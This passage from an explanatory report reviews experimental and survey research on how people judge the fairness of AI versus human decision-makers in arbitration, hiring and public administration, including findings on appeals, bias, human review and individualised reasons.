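Bigman and Gray asked whether the decision-maker *should* make such decisions or ought to be forbidden from making them, which is closer to legitimacy than to procedural justice. This may help explain why they found much larger gaps than the half a point on a seven-point scale in the camera and bail experiments. They also chose matters of life, death and liberty, which may call for more compassion than a dispute over a $2,500 camera.

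### No exceptions

A third complaint is that a machine will apply a rule even when the rule is wrong for the case. *People prefer moral discretion to algorithms* (Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2022) studied this in experiments with real money. The machine was a computer that only applied a rule for dividing money, not a scoring algorithm or a conversational system.

In the first experiment, 60 students worked in pairs, positioning sliders on a screen for eight minutes to earn money for a shared budget. The computer then doubled the earnings of one randomly chosen partner, so that the two could disagree about who deserved what. Thirty other participants had each chosen one of six rules for dividing such a budget, and the computer had picked one of their choices at random.

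Before starting work, the students chose whether a human or a computer would apply this rule to them, without knowing what the rule was. The human could look at what each partner had earned and then keep the rule or switch to another of the six. The computer would always apply the original rule. Choosing cost ten cents, which students with no preference could keep. Of the students, 55% chose the human, 18% chose the computer and 27% expressed no preference.

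In the Hamburg experiment, by contrast, most participants chose the algorithm. That algorithm drew on several hundred people's views about how to divide particular earnings, whereas the computer here applied a single rule, drawn by lot before anyone had done any work. So people may object less to machines than to decisions made before anyone has looked at their case.

Unlike the computer, the human in the first experiment was free to change the rule, so the students could have been attracted by that freedom or by having a human decide. To separate the two explanations, Jauernig and colleagues also introduced a rule-bound human, who could change the rule only by giving up the whole €10 fee for the job. The second experiment in *People prefer moral discretion to algorithms* found that people valued the human's freedom to depart from the rule rather than having a human for its own sake.

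The missing comparison is with a machine that has the same freedom. That would have been hard to arrange in 2020, but an operator can now instruct a language model to consider the circumstances and make exceptions. It might not make the exceptions people hope for. When Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal, sympathy for the defendant did not affect its decisions, though it had affected those of professional judges. Students who had decided the same case also ignored sympathy, so strict rule-following isn't unique to machines.

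People also object to machines that seem too willing to sacrifice one person's interests for a better overall result. According to Chicago Booth, experiments by Dietvorst and Bartels found that most people expect an algorithm to maximise a specific outcome. Many accept this when they want directions, but not when the choice is moral. Myers and Everett, in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (2025), found something similar in four studies with 2,604 participants. People expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian, or roughly, more willing to do whatever brings the most total benefit, and they distrusted advisers who reasoned that way.

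People can want discretion for instrumental reasons. Someone who expects rules to fit badly may think a flexible decision-maker will get more cases right. The students had little basis for judging this, because they didn't know the rule or what the human would replace it with. There is less room for discretion in John's case, because the two sides disagree only about the facts. A human arbitrator might still take pity on him and award half the money, but the shop might not think that was fair.

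### Fewer mistakes, or a human regardless?

A preregistered experiment from mid-2026 tests more directly whether people value procedures only for preventing mistakes. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to each make eight choices between pairs of hypothetical hiring systems. Participants read a list of features but were not told whether the AI was a scoring algorithm or a conversational system.

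This was a *conjoint experiment*, in which researchers randomly and independently vary several features of the options. The systems differed in who decided (the AI alone, a human after the AI had screened applicants, or a human after the AI had made suggestions) and in the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%). They also differed in whether they offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human review after rejection (an appeal), and an independent audit for bias.

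Because the error rate varied separately from everything else, Wang and colleagues could check whether people valued an appeal more when there were more mistakes to correct. We can write its value as:

value of an appeal = *a* + *b* × error rate

Here *a* is how much people value an appeal regardless of how often the system errs, and *b* is how much more they value it as errors increase. If appeals reversed half of all wrongful rejections, they would help 5 out of 100 qualified applicants when the system wrongly rejected 10% of them, and 15 when it wrongly rejected 30%. Someone who wanted an appeal only to correct errors should therefore value it three times as much in the second system, and *a* would be zero.

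Offering an appeal raised the chance that people chose a system by an average of 15.6 percentage points, and this effect hardly changed with the error rate. If people valued appeals only for correcting errors, the effect should have grown from roughly 8 points at the lowest error rate to 23 at the highest.

| Feature | Average effect on being chosen | Change as errors rise from 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
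| A human decides | +27.2 points | −4.6 points |
| Appeal | +15.6 | +0.1 |
| Human evaluation from the start | +12.9 | +0.5 |
| Explanation | +12.8 | +1.0 |
| Bias audit | +6.8 | +1.2 |

Wang and colleagues decided in advance to treat any change under 5 points as negligible, so that they could distinguish evidence of no meaningful change from a failure to detect one. For an appeal, the 90% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to +2.2, well inside that limit. The experiment was large enough to rule out anything close to the tripling in the example.

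The result for human decision-makers is harder to classify. Their advantage shrank slightly at the highest error rate, by more than the researchers' standard for a negligible change, but this shrinkage disappeared under a different statistical model. The advantage didn't grow, as it should have if people wanted a human mainly to catch the AI's mistakes.

The stated error rate also applied to the whole system, including any human in it, so a system that wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants did so whether or not a human made the final decision. People still chose the version with a human 28.5 percentage points more often. If they believed the figures, they can't have been trying to avoid wrongful rejections. Some may have disbelieved the figures, as readers of the bail story may have, or expected a human to be better in ways the error rate didn't measure.

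Another result supports this. People slightly preferred a human who received the AI's suggestions to one who saw only the applicants who had passed the AI's screening. Only a human who received suggestions could accept a good applicant whom the AI had recommended rejecting, and this would matter much more in a system with many errors. But the preference was no greater when the error rate was 30% than when it was 10%.

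The remaining value may not be intrinsic. Wang and colleagues point out that people may lose faith in an appeal as errors mount, which would offset its greater usefulness. People may also take an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. Or they may judge each feature separately, without using the error rate to work out what an appeal is worth. They clearly noticed the error rate, since cutting it from 30% to 10% made them 28.5 points more likely to choose a system, about as much as adding a human did.

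The best reason to take the intrinsic explanation seriously is that it fits older evidence from a quite different method. In the 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, students thought a procedure was fairer if they could speak, even when they spoke too late to affect the decision.

Hiring resembles a dispute in that somebody with power over the result judges a person, often from documents, and that person may want a chance to challenge the decision. Participants also had to imagine that the system would judge them, whereas readers of the camera story judged what happened to John.

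But a job applicant has no opponent. In this experiment, an appeal has no downside for the applicant and threatens nobody else, while in arbitration it would let the loser reopen a case that the winner thought was over. Parties who don't yet know whether they will win or lose may well value an appeal less. The experiment also counted only one kind of mistake, rejecting a qualified applicant. An arbitrator can make mistakes against either party, and each one benefits the other party.

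Hiring is also an assessment of the person, so people have more reason to worry about being reduced to a number than they do in a dispute about a lens. Applicants who dislike one employer's system can apply elsewhere, while John already agreed to arbitration when he bought the camera. The finding that people want a human to have the final say probably carries over to arbitration, but the effect may be larger or smaller.

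### What better performance could change

If people want a human because they expect AI to overlook evidence or reason badly, better AI could remove that reason. Chen and colleagues' analysis suggests that these doubts explain more of the fairness gap than the lack of understanding or voice does. But people would have to notice the improvement. The interview study suggests that a list of what the software considers won't convince them, but that watching it handle their own evidence might work better.

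People's wish for exceptions depends more on how a system decides cases than on how accurate it is. An AI arbitrator that made sensible exceptions to rules might satisfy people who only want someone to look at their case. It wouldn't satisfy those who want exceptions made out of compassion, unless they believed the system felt compassion.

Greater accuracy can't remove some objections to AI arbitrators. Some people object to a decision-maker without feelings, or to being judged by how other people have behaved. Some want a human to have the final say even when the error rates are equal. Whether these are good reasons for keeping a human is a separate, philosophical question.

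Better performance can outweigh a reason for preferring a human, even when it doesn't remove that reason. In another of Bigman and Gray's experiments, 201 people chose whether a doctor or a computer called HealthComp should decide about a child's surgery. When both had a 75% success rate, only 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate rose to 95%, 72% chose it, while 28% still preferred the doctor.

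This depended on people seeing the doctor and the computer side by side. In another version of Bigman and Gray's study, 409 people each read about only one of them and rated how acceptable it was for that one to decide. Raising the success rate from 75% to 95% made no detectable difference to the ratings of either, although everyone had read that doctors average 75%. A customer whose terms of purchase name a single AI arbitrator is in a similar position, and its accuracy may not persuade them unless the company also shows how often human arbitrators get such cases wrong.

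## When does the preference shrink or reverse?

The preference for a human reverses most clearly when people expect that human to be biased against them. In some studies it also disappears for simple tasks, or among people who feel that the human institution doesn't represent them. The same people can also give opposite answers when asked who would be more impartial and who should decide. Most of this evidence is about jobs, university places and public services, not disputes, and much of it predates conversational AI.

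### When the human might be biased

In 2022, researchers in Ireland, Canada and New Zealand published three experiments on bias. They recruited participants through the website Prolific, and none of the participants had anything at stake. In the first experiment, about 120 people imagined applying for jobs at two companies. An experienced manager would use personal judgment to decide whether to hire them at one company, while an AI program would decide using large amounts of data at the other.

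Participants rated which procedure was more impartial on a slider from −10 (the human manager) to +10 (the AI). The average was 4.18, a large effect of 0.81 standard deviations in the AI's favor. Yet 77% wanted the manager to decide about them. They also tended to think the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job, and one complained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm".

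So people may prefer a human arbitrator partly because they hope to influence one, but the other side in a dispute can hope for the same. If the shop could charm the arbitrator as easily as John could, he might lose his refund that way, and he might then prefer an arbitrator that neither side could charm.

In the second experiment, 369 people chose between a human and an AI for four decisions, about hiring, layoffs, university admission and a loan. They read that the human was biased towards people with certain characteristics, such as a particular race, gender or age, and that the AI ignored these characteristics. Some participants read that they had the favoured characteristics, some that they lacked them, and some that they didn't know whether they had them.

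In the third, 318 people imagined managing a shop and applying for a better job. For some, the shop was large and prestigious, and people in the industry respected them. For others, it was small and insignificant, and people looked down on them. All participants chose whether a manager or an AI would interview them.

| What participants knew | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: human biased in their favour | 63% | 37% |
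| Second experiment: human biased, direction unknown | 37% | 63% |
| Second experiment: human biased against them | 19% | 81% |
| Third experiment: industry respects them | 81% | 19% |
| Third experiment: industry looks down on them | 59% | 41% |

The second row is the most relevant to arbitration, because parties who suspect an arbitrator of bias may not know which side it would help. Most people in that position chose the AI. But in the third experiment, where participants had to work out for themselves that the manager might be prejudiced, most still chose the human, although expecting prejudice doubled the AI's share.

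The two experiments probably differ because the second stated as a fact that the human was biased and the AI was not, which left people little reason to choose the human. The third is also harder to interpret, because participants with the less prestigious job felt less qualified than the other candidates, and this could have affected their choice even if they expected no prejudice. In the Hamburg experiment on dividing earnings, where a majority chose the algorithm anyway, a hint of bias over taste in paintings made no difference to the choice. People may need a fairly definite suspicion of bias before they change their minds.

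John may suspect that the arbitrator wants to keep the shop's business, because the shop's terms sent him to arbitration. Replacing the arbitrator with software would help only if he trusted the software more, and the shop's terms would have imposed the software on him too. An experimenter can declare an AI neutral, but a company would have to persuade its customers that it is.

### Studies that disagree

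*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies with over 25,000 observations. Fourteen of the studies compared the perceived fairness of human and algorithmic decisions, and their results conflict. In several studies of criminal justice, hiring and dividing up shared tasks, people thought humans were fairer, mainly because they believed algorithms ignore context. In a study of university admissions, people thought the algorithm was fairer in both its procedure and its results. Other studies found no significant difference.

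The review's clearest result in favour of AI comes from Helberger, Araujo and de Vreese (2020), *Who is the fairest of them all?*, which asked a representative sample of 958 adults in the Netherlands whether a human or an AI would make a fairer decision. The review reports that 54% said AI and 33% said a human, but these percentages leave out the 289 people who gave no clear answer. Of the whole sample, 38% said AI, still well ahead of the 23% who said a human. Another 30% gave no clear answer, and the remaining 9% said that it depended, that the two were equally fair or that they should work together.

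A quarter of respondents mentioned emotions when explaining their answers in their own words. Among the 585 who clearly chose one side, 22% thought AI was fairer because it has no feelings, and 9% thought humans were fairer because they have them. One person feared that a robot judge would never consider mitigating circumstances. Another said that an AI would fine a driver for running a red light, while a human could take a medical emergency into account.

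Many of those who chose AI seem to have understood "fairer" as "less swayed by feelings". If so, their answers don't conflict with the job experiment, in which people thought the AI was more impartial but still wanted the manager. Nobody asked the Dutch respondents which they would want to decide their own case. They also weren't thinking of a system they could talk to, since *Automated Decision-Making Fairness in an AI-driven World* (Araujo, de Vreese and colleagues, 2018) reported on the survey four years before ChatGPT appeared.

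The DRA Lab's *Online Justice Systems* describes a scoping review by University of Haifa researchers on how AI affects trust and legitimacy in courts and in less formal dispute resolution. Two of its four authors, Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, conclude in a separate chapter that preferences about AI in law are "highly contextual". One study they cite found that people viewed AI more favourably than humans in the early stages of a case and less favourably in the later ones, which is when an arbitrator issues an award.

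They also describe a study by Benjamin Minhao Chen and Zhiyu Li on technology in Chinese justice. Almost 88% of respondents, including people who preferred a human, thought that machine learning would make legal outcomes more certain. As in the job experiment, some people recognised an advantage of the machine but still didn't want it to decide.

### The task, the case and the stakes

One explanation for the conflicting results is that people trust machines with some tasks and not others. Starke and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee in which people thought algorithms and humans were equally fair at tasks that needed mechanical skills, but thought humans were fairer at tasks that needed human skills, because algorithms seemed to lack intuition and couldn't make subjective judgments.

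John's dispute could fit either category. Comparing a photograph of his lens with one of a clean lens seems mechanical, but deciding whether he damaged the lens himself and is lying about it seems to need human judgment. Customers might object less to an arbitration service's AI if the service describes the work as inspecting photographs rather than assessing customers' honesty.

The preference can reverse depending on how complex the decision is. Nagtegaal found in 2021 that people thought humans were fairer at highly complex decisions, because they expected algorithms to miss individual circumstances. For simple decisions, they thought algorithms were fairer, because they saw humans as subjective and biased.

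This seems to conflict with the divorce experiments by Yalcin and colleagues, in which emotional difficulty slightly reduced trust in the algorithm but technical difficulty had no significant effect. The results are compatible if people care more about what makes a case hard than about how hard it is. A mortgage adds calculations, which people expect computers to be good at, while unusual personal circumstances require someone to judge how much they matter. A construction arbitration with 10,000 invoices might therefore seem more suitable for AI than a short dispute between two brothers over the family shop, but none of these studies tested such cases.

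The evidence on stakes is contradictory. Bigman and Gray found a strong preference for humans in decisions about surgery and parole, while Chen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fairness gap was larger for a prison sentence than for a camera. *In AI we trust?* reports an experiment in which a national sample of 958 people often rated AI decisions as highly as human ones, or higher. According to Starke and colleagues, these participants saw no overall difference in fairness between the two, but thought AI was fairer for high-impact decisions in health and justice.

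High stakes may make people care more about getting the decision right. Starke and colleagues describe another study, by Srivastava and colleagues, in which people judging algorithms that predicted crime or skin cancer gave more weight to accuracy, and less to equality between groups, when more was at stake. Higher stakes would then give people who believe AI is more accurate a stronger reason to choose it, and those who expect it to overlook things a stronger reason to refuse it. If so, raising the stakes would divide people further without changing the average preference much.

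### Winning and losing

People think much better of an AI's procedure when the AI gives them what they want. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, tested this with 929 adults in Germany. Each participant went through four imaginary scenarios, in which an AI allocated work tasks, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places. They entered their preferences, then waited while the AI supposedly considered these along with those of 40 other people. Each person got what they wanted in two scenarios, which the researchers picked at random.

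| Rating | Scale | Increase when participants got what they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the procedure | 1–5 | 0.83 |
| Fairness of the outcome | 1–5 | 1.44 |
| Trust in the AI | 1–5 | 0.65 |
| Acceptance of the decision | 1–5 | 0.69 |
| Intention to use the AI | 1–7 | 0.86 |

A favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of perceived fairness, raising ratings of the procedure by about a fifth of the scale's range. The gap between human and algorithm in the experiments on John's cases was smaller, at half a point on a seven-point scale, or about a twelfth of the range. Comparing different studies is rough, but the Hamburg experiment measured both effects on the same people and also found that losing mattered far more than who decided.

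Participants in the German experiment also rated each task from 0 ("entirely human") to 100 ("entirely mechanical"). A rating one standard deviation higher, or nearly 30 points more mechanical, went with a procedural fairness rating 0.09 points higher. This is a small effect, although Esch and colleagues describe the influence of task type as strong. They report a Bayes factor of about 2,400, which means that the data were about 2,400 times more likely under a model that included the effect than under one that didn't. That is good evidence that the effect exists, but it doesn't measure the effect's size.

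People who are comfortable with AI may both rate tasks as more mechanical and rate the AI as fairer, so the link between these ratings may not be an effect of the task itself. Participants disagreed widely about how mechanical each task was, and the average ratings of all four tasks were between 44 and 50.

The experiment had no human decision-maker, so it can't show whether winners mind an AI less than losers do. To find out, researchers would need to assign both the outcome and the decision-maker at random. Participants also knew they wouldn't really receive a garden plot or a kindergarten place, and a real loss might matter more.

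Starke and colleagues report that in a 2018 study by A. J. Wang, people generally thought human decisions were fairer but were more willing to accept a discriminatory outcome from an algorithm than from a human. One possible reason is that people attribute discrimination to prejudice when a human decides, but to a fault when a machine does. If so, a losing party who would suspect a human arbitrator of disliking him might resent the same mistake less if an AI made it.

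People's expectations affect how they react to losing. In a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues, participants thought an algorithm was less fair the further its result was from the one they had predicted. A customer who expects a refund would therefore probably judge an AI arbitrator harshly for refusing it, while one who claimed without much hope might be more forgiving.

The effect of winning also differs between groups. Starke and colleagues describe an experiment by Ruotong Wang and colleagues in which people with less education rated an algorithm's decision as fairer when they benefited from it, while people with more education gave the same ratings whether they benefited or not. A service that asked only winners about fairness could therefore overestimate how fair its customers think it is, by an amount that depends on who those customers are.

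### Trust in institutions and experience with AI

Whether people accept a machine also depends on what they think of the humans it would replace. In an American policing experiment by Miller and Keiser, described by Starke and colleagues, Black participants thought automated decisions were fairer than human ones only when they felt their group was poorly represented among the human decision-makers. This suggests that they were responding to poor representation rather than expressing a general liking for technology.

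Distrust of an institution can reduce the preference for humans without reversing it. This may help explain why the human-AI fairness gap in the later study by Chen and colleagues was smaller among Black participants, though they still favoured humans.

People who consider a court biased may assume that an AI judge it buys is biased too. *Humans vs. AI* (2023), a survey of 6,643 people in ten European countries, found that trust and political attitudes generally influence what people think of automated decisions, especially in the media. Someone with little trust in institutions might therefore prefer the AI because it isn't a judge, or reject it because a court runs it. To separate these effects, a survey would have to ask about the AI and the organisation behind it separately.

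Studies of familiarity with AI have mixed results. Starke and colleagues report that in a 2017 laboratory study of dividing rent, chores and other things, people who knew more about programming thought algorithms were less fair. In the Dutch experiment on media, health and justice, people with more knowledge thought automated decisions were fairer. So did participants who felt able to protect their data online, while those more concerned about the use of personal data tended to think the decisions were less fair. Knowing how an algorithm works can make its flaws more obvious or make it less mysterious, so knowledge may not always have the same effect.

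None of these measures is the same as having had an AI decide one's dispute. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evidence on the British justice system, identified 45 tools in use or development. Most were for internal use, so litigants may never deal with them directly, and few had a publicly available evaluation. The tools courts already use therefore provide little evidence of whether people get used to automated decisions.

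Little of the older research allows a comparison between countries. Of the 39 studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed, 23 took place in the United States, one in China and one in South Korea. The Dutch survey and the American experiments on John's cases also differ in the question, the kind of decision and how much they told people about the machine, so comparing them doesn't show whether the Dutch trust AI more than Americans do.

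### How to get opposite answers

The wording of a question can determine whether people favour the AI or the human. Participants in the job experiment favoured the AI when asked which procedure was more impartial, and the human when asked which they would choose. *In AI we trust?* found a similar difference between general and specific questions. People worried about the risks of automated decisions and had mixed opinions about their fairness to society, yet often rated specific AI decisions as highly as human ones.

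Even within a single questionnaire, whether people rate humans or algorithms higher can depend on the quality being rated. Starke and colleagues describe a study by Kaibel and colleagues in which Germans and Americans rated algorithms higher for consistency and humans higher for personableness. Both qualities can count towards procedural fairness, and studies differ in how much their questions cover each.

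Whether an AI or a human seems fairer can depend on the mix of questions in the questionnaire. In an invented example, people rate an AI 5.5 out of 7 for consistency and 3.5 for personal treatment, and a human 4.5 and 5.5. With three questions about consistency and one about personal treatment, the AI averages (3 × 5.5 + 3.5) / 4 = 5.0 and the human (3 × 4.5 + 5.5) / 4 = 4.75, so the AI seems fairer. With one question about consistency and three about personal treatment, the AI averages 4.0 and the human 5.25, so the human seems fairer even though people's opinions haven't changed. Starke and colleagues found no validated scale designed for algorithms, and seven of the studies they reviewed used only one question, which leaves people to decide for themselves what "fair" means.

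Results also depend on which human and which machine the researchers describe. In the 2022 experiments, most participants chose an experienced manager over the AI, but chose the AI over a prejudiced official. Jauernig and colleagues compared a human who could change a rule with a computer that couldn't, and participants preferred the human. Each result is valid for the comparison tested, but doesn't show whether people prefer humans or machines in general. For John, the realistic comparison might be between an AI that replies the same day and an overworked arbitrator who spends two minutes on his photographs.

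The preference can depend on whether people know that a human or a machine is involved. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy describe experiments by Eike Schneiders and colleagues on legal advice from lawyers and from a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Participants were more willing to act on the AI's advice than the lawyers' when they didn't know the source, but relied more on the lawyers' advice when they did. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people follow a social norm of trusting humans more. If they are right, the preference could weaken as using AI for legal questions becomes more normal, even if the quality of its advice stays the same. But people can ignore advice, so they may be slower to accept a machine whose decisions bind them.

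## Do explanations and human involvement make AI decisions more acceptable?

Explanations and human involvement usually make AI decisions more acceptable. Americans in one experiment thought officials who used an algorithm but still examined every case were fairer than officials working alone. In a German experiment, explaining why an automated system had reached its decision in a particular case removed about two-thirds of the gap between human and machine. Both experiments were about public authorities, and the people affected had no opponent arguing against them.

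### How much of the work must a human do?

A hybrid procedure eliminated the fairness gap in the 2026 replication by Chen and colleagues, but the human's share of the work can vary widely. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, tested how much this matters to people. They recruited 1,598 Americans on Mechanical Turk, each of whom read about one of four procedures:

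- A human analyses the case and decides.
- An algorithm assesses the case, but a human always analyses it too before deciding.
- An algorithm assesses the case, and a human usually relies on it, analysing only some cases personally.
- An algorithm decides, and no human can override it.

Participants rated the fairness of their procedure from 1 to 7 in three settings. Police wanted to predict violent crime in different parts of a city, a school board wanted to admit applicants who were likely to graduate, and an immigration officer had to place refugees where they could find work. Participants didn't learn how any case turned out, so disappointment with a result can't have affected their ratings.

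| Procedure | Average | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| Human checks every case | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Human checks some cases | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

People thought decisions were fairest when a human checked every case with an algorithm's help. They rated this fairer than a human deciding alone in policing and refugee placement, and about as fair in school admissions. When a human checked only some cases, people rated it about as fair as a human deciding alone in policing and refugee placement, but 0.29 points lower in school admissions, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

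Averaged over the three settings, having a human check some cases scored only 0.05 points lower than having a human decide alone. About 400 people read about each procedure, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.2 points, so the true difference could be as large as the one between a human alone and an algorithm alone. The results suggest that people accept a lot of delegation, but they don't show that people see no difference.

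Participants knew that the human usually relied on the algorithm, so they didn't take human approval to mean careful review. But they judged the procedure as a whole, without knowing whether anyone had examined a particular case. Suppose an arbitrator has 40 cases that each take half an hour to examine. Examining one in four takes 5 hours instead of 20, but there is a 75% chance that nobody looks at John's photographs. John might accept this arrangement in advance and still be furious to learn that nobody examined his case.

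Checking every case avoids this problem but saves little or no labour, because the human still does the whole job. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach acknowledge that the procedure people like best gives up much of the efficiency that makes algorithms attractive. The procedure might still be worthwhile if the algorithm catches mistakes the human would miss.

People seem to expect human checks to make an algorithm's assessments more accurate. Participants rated how accurate they thought each procedure's assessments were, from 1 to 7. The average was 5.20 when a human checked every case, 5.01 when a human checked some, 4.90 for a human alone and 4.83 for an algorithm alone. A mediation analysis suggested that this perceived accuracy explained much of the advantage of checking every case over a human working alone.

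Participants thought the algorithm deciding alone was about as accurate as a human deciding alone but still rated it 0.25 points less fair, so beliefs about accuracy did not explain why they disliked it. In the bail experiment by Chen and colleagues, however, doubts about accuracy seemed to explain part of the gap. A weakness of both studies is that they asked about accuracy after fairness, but the newer result is further evidence that people want some human involvement for reasons other than preventing mistakes.

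The policing results are different because people had a low opinion of the police officer, whom they rated no higher than an algorithm when each decided alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest this may reflect distrust of the American police after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. Even so, participants thought the fairest procedure was for an officer and an algorithm to assess every case together. People may want each to check the other, which would also make sense in arbitration if John suspected the arbitrator favoured the shop.

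The school was the only setting where a group made the decision, and also where a human decision without AI did best. The researchers say they can't tell whether this was because people liked having a board or because they thought school admissions were especially important. If people liked having a board, a tribunal of three human arbitrators might be harder for AI to match than a single arbitrator.

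Other studies also suggest that people don't mind a human decision-maker getting help from a computer. In a 2018 experiment by Simmons with 600 participants, cited by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, people thought bail decisions were equally fair whether or not a computer program assisted the judge. The public employees in Nagtegaal's study rated a combination of human and algorithm higher than an algorithm alone and lower than a human alone, though the difference from a human alone was not detectable.

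These findings matter for laws that require human involvement. Under EU data protection law, with some exceptions, nobody should be subject to a fully automated decision. An organisation might try to comply by appointing someone who can overrule the software but rarely looks at a case. This might not satisfy a court, but the American results suggest that it would do little harm to the organisation's perceived fairness, at least until something went wrong.

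### Which parts of the work can software do?

People may care about what the software does as well as how often a human checks it. In 2021, researchers asked 269 people in Lithuania about four stages of a judge's work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out, which includes writing it up. For each stage, participants chose the level of automation, from none to full, that they thought would best ensure a fair verdict.

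About 40% chose an intermediate level of automation for gathering information, which includes finding legislation and similar cases. Only 17% to 21% did so for analysing the information, choosing the decision or carrying it out, where a low level was the most popular choice. Preferences did not detectably differ between these three stages. Participants who worked in law wanted even less automation than others for carrying out the decision.

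If this holds for arbitration, people would be most comfortable with AI as a research assistant. They would be less comfortable with an AI that drafts the whole award for a human to approve, because drafting involves analysing the evidence, choosing the outcome and writing it up. Lawyers might object to the drafting most of all, and clients often rely on their lawyers' opinion of a procedure.

This seems at odds with the American experiment, in which people readily accepted a human who left most of the analysis to an algorithm. But the Lithuanians chose the level of automation they thought best, while the Americans rated a single procedure without seeing any alternatives. Someone who prefers a judge to do all the analysis can still give a reasonable score to one who doesn't. The Lithuanians were also thinking about the fairness of the verdict rather than the procedure.

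The survey is weaker evidence than an experiment. The researchers recruited people through a legal news site, Facebook groups, universities and personal contacts, and more than half had experience of court. The questions were about judges in general, so they don't show whether people would want more automation in a dispute over a camera than in a murder trial.

Gathering information may also be a smaller part of an arbitrator's job than of a judge's in countries with inquisitorial courts, where judges look for evidence themselves. In a consumer arbitration like John's, he and the shop send in the photographs and emails, and the arbitrator mostly decides what they show. Automating only information gathering, the work people are happiest to automate, might therefore save less time in arbitration than in those courts.

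### Giving reasons for a particular decision

Someone who loses a case decided by an AI might at least want to know why. The EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to a "meaningful explanation" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but does not specify what form the explanation should take. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested several forms with 4,250 people in Germany, recruited to match the population in age, gender and education.

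Participants read three decisions by public authorities. An Afghan asylum seeker in Cologne had asked to move to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother had applied for a bilingual daycare place within walking distance of home, and a graduate in business psychology had applied for a master's degree in psychology. Half of the participants read letters signed by an official, and the others read unsigned letters stating that the decision was entirely automated.

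The researchers also varied the reasons. In the daycare case, some participants read only that the authority couldn't offer a place. Others also read one of the following:

- An empty reason: the authority allocates places under "the applicable regulations".
- A general rule: allocation depends on the capacity of the centres that parents select, so that children can attend near home and from the date they need.
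- The rule and the cause in this case: the centres the mother chose had no free places.
- The rule and a *counterfactual*, which describes what would have changed the result: the authority could have made an offer if she had considered centres further away.

The cause and the counterfactual are *individualised* reasons, because they apply the rule to the mother's own application. An AI arbitrator could also give John an individualised reason, for example that the mark could not be on the lens because it moved from one photograph to the next. It would be giving an empty reason if it told him only that it had applied the shop's terms, and a general rule if it told him only that customers can return goods that arrive damaged.

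Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant. The researchers averaged the two ratings, which were very closely correlated. This table shows how much each kind of reason raised that average, after adjusting for participants' characteristics, and how much lower automated decisions still scored than human ones.

| Reasons given | Human decisions | Automated decisions | Remaining gap |
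|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.58 |
| Empty reason | +0.40 | +0.30 | 0.68 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 | 0.44 |
| Counterfactual | +0.74 | +1.10 | 0.21 |
| Cause | +0.82 | +1.21 | 0.19 |

Individualised reasons helped automated decisions more than human ones. Stating the cause raised ratings of human decisions by 0.82 points and of automated decisions by 1.21, so the lead of human decisions fell from 0.58 to 0.19. The extra benefit for automated decisions was about 0.39 points (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.64). Henning and Langenbach had not predicted this difference, so the experiment is worth repeating, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

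The researchers conclude that individualised reasons effectively closed the gap in some settings. This is convincing for university admission, where only 0.06 to 0.08 points remained. In the refugee case, however, 0.18 to 0.22 points remained, about as much as in the results overall. That gap wasn't statistically significant because the analysis used only a third of the ratings. In the daycare case, a gap of 0.26 to 0.36 points was still clearly detectable, compared with 0.63 when the authority gave no reasons.

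Giving reasons for a decision mattered more than having a human make it. An automated decision that stated the cause scored about 0.64 points higher than a human decision without reasons. Interpretability alone had less effect in the bail experiment by Chen and colleagues, perhaps because readers learned only that John could follow the reasoning, while the German participants could read the reasons themselves.

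The experiment may also explain why telling students an algorithm's general criteria beforehand didn't make its evaluation seem fairer in the study by Newman and colleagues. In Germany, too, a general rule was not significantly more helpful for automated decisions than for human ones. People may think an algorithm can follow a rule but still want evidence that it has understood their case.

Empty reasons gave almost no information but still raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points. This finding is less reassuring, because a company could make its AI arbitrator seem fairer by adding a sentence that applies equally to every customer. A real reason would raise ratings much more, but it requires more work and is easier for the customer to dispute.

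German administrative law sometimes exempts automated decisions from the duty to give reasons. If Henning and Langenbach are right, giving reasons would increase acceptance most for these decisions.

### When the loser disputes the reason

The reasons in the German experiment were all fairly clear and hard to dispute. If a daycare centre is full, the mother may be angry with the government for building too few centres, but she can't easily say that the authority misjudged her. Henning and Langenbach say it is still an open question how reasons would work in decisions that are more contested or require discretion.

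A specific reason may make a sound decision more acceptable and a bad one less so. If the AI arbitrator tells John that the mark moves between photographs, he can look at them again. If he sees that it does move, he might realise he was wrong and accept the decision more readily than if he had received no reason. But if the mark is in the same place every time, the explanation shows him that the arbitrator made a mistake. It is good that specific reasons can expose mistakes, but this is a risk for a company that wants fewer complaints.

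Overall, participants did not rate causal and counterfactual explanations significantly differently. This is useful because it is often impossible to identify the cause of a complex machine-learning system's decision, but possible to test what would have changed it. In the daycare case, though, participants thought the causal explanation was fairer, perhaps because the mother had asked for a place within walking distance and the counterfactual was that she could have had one further away.

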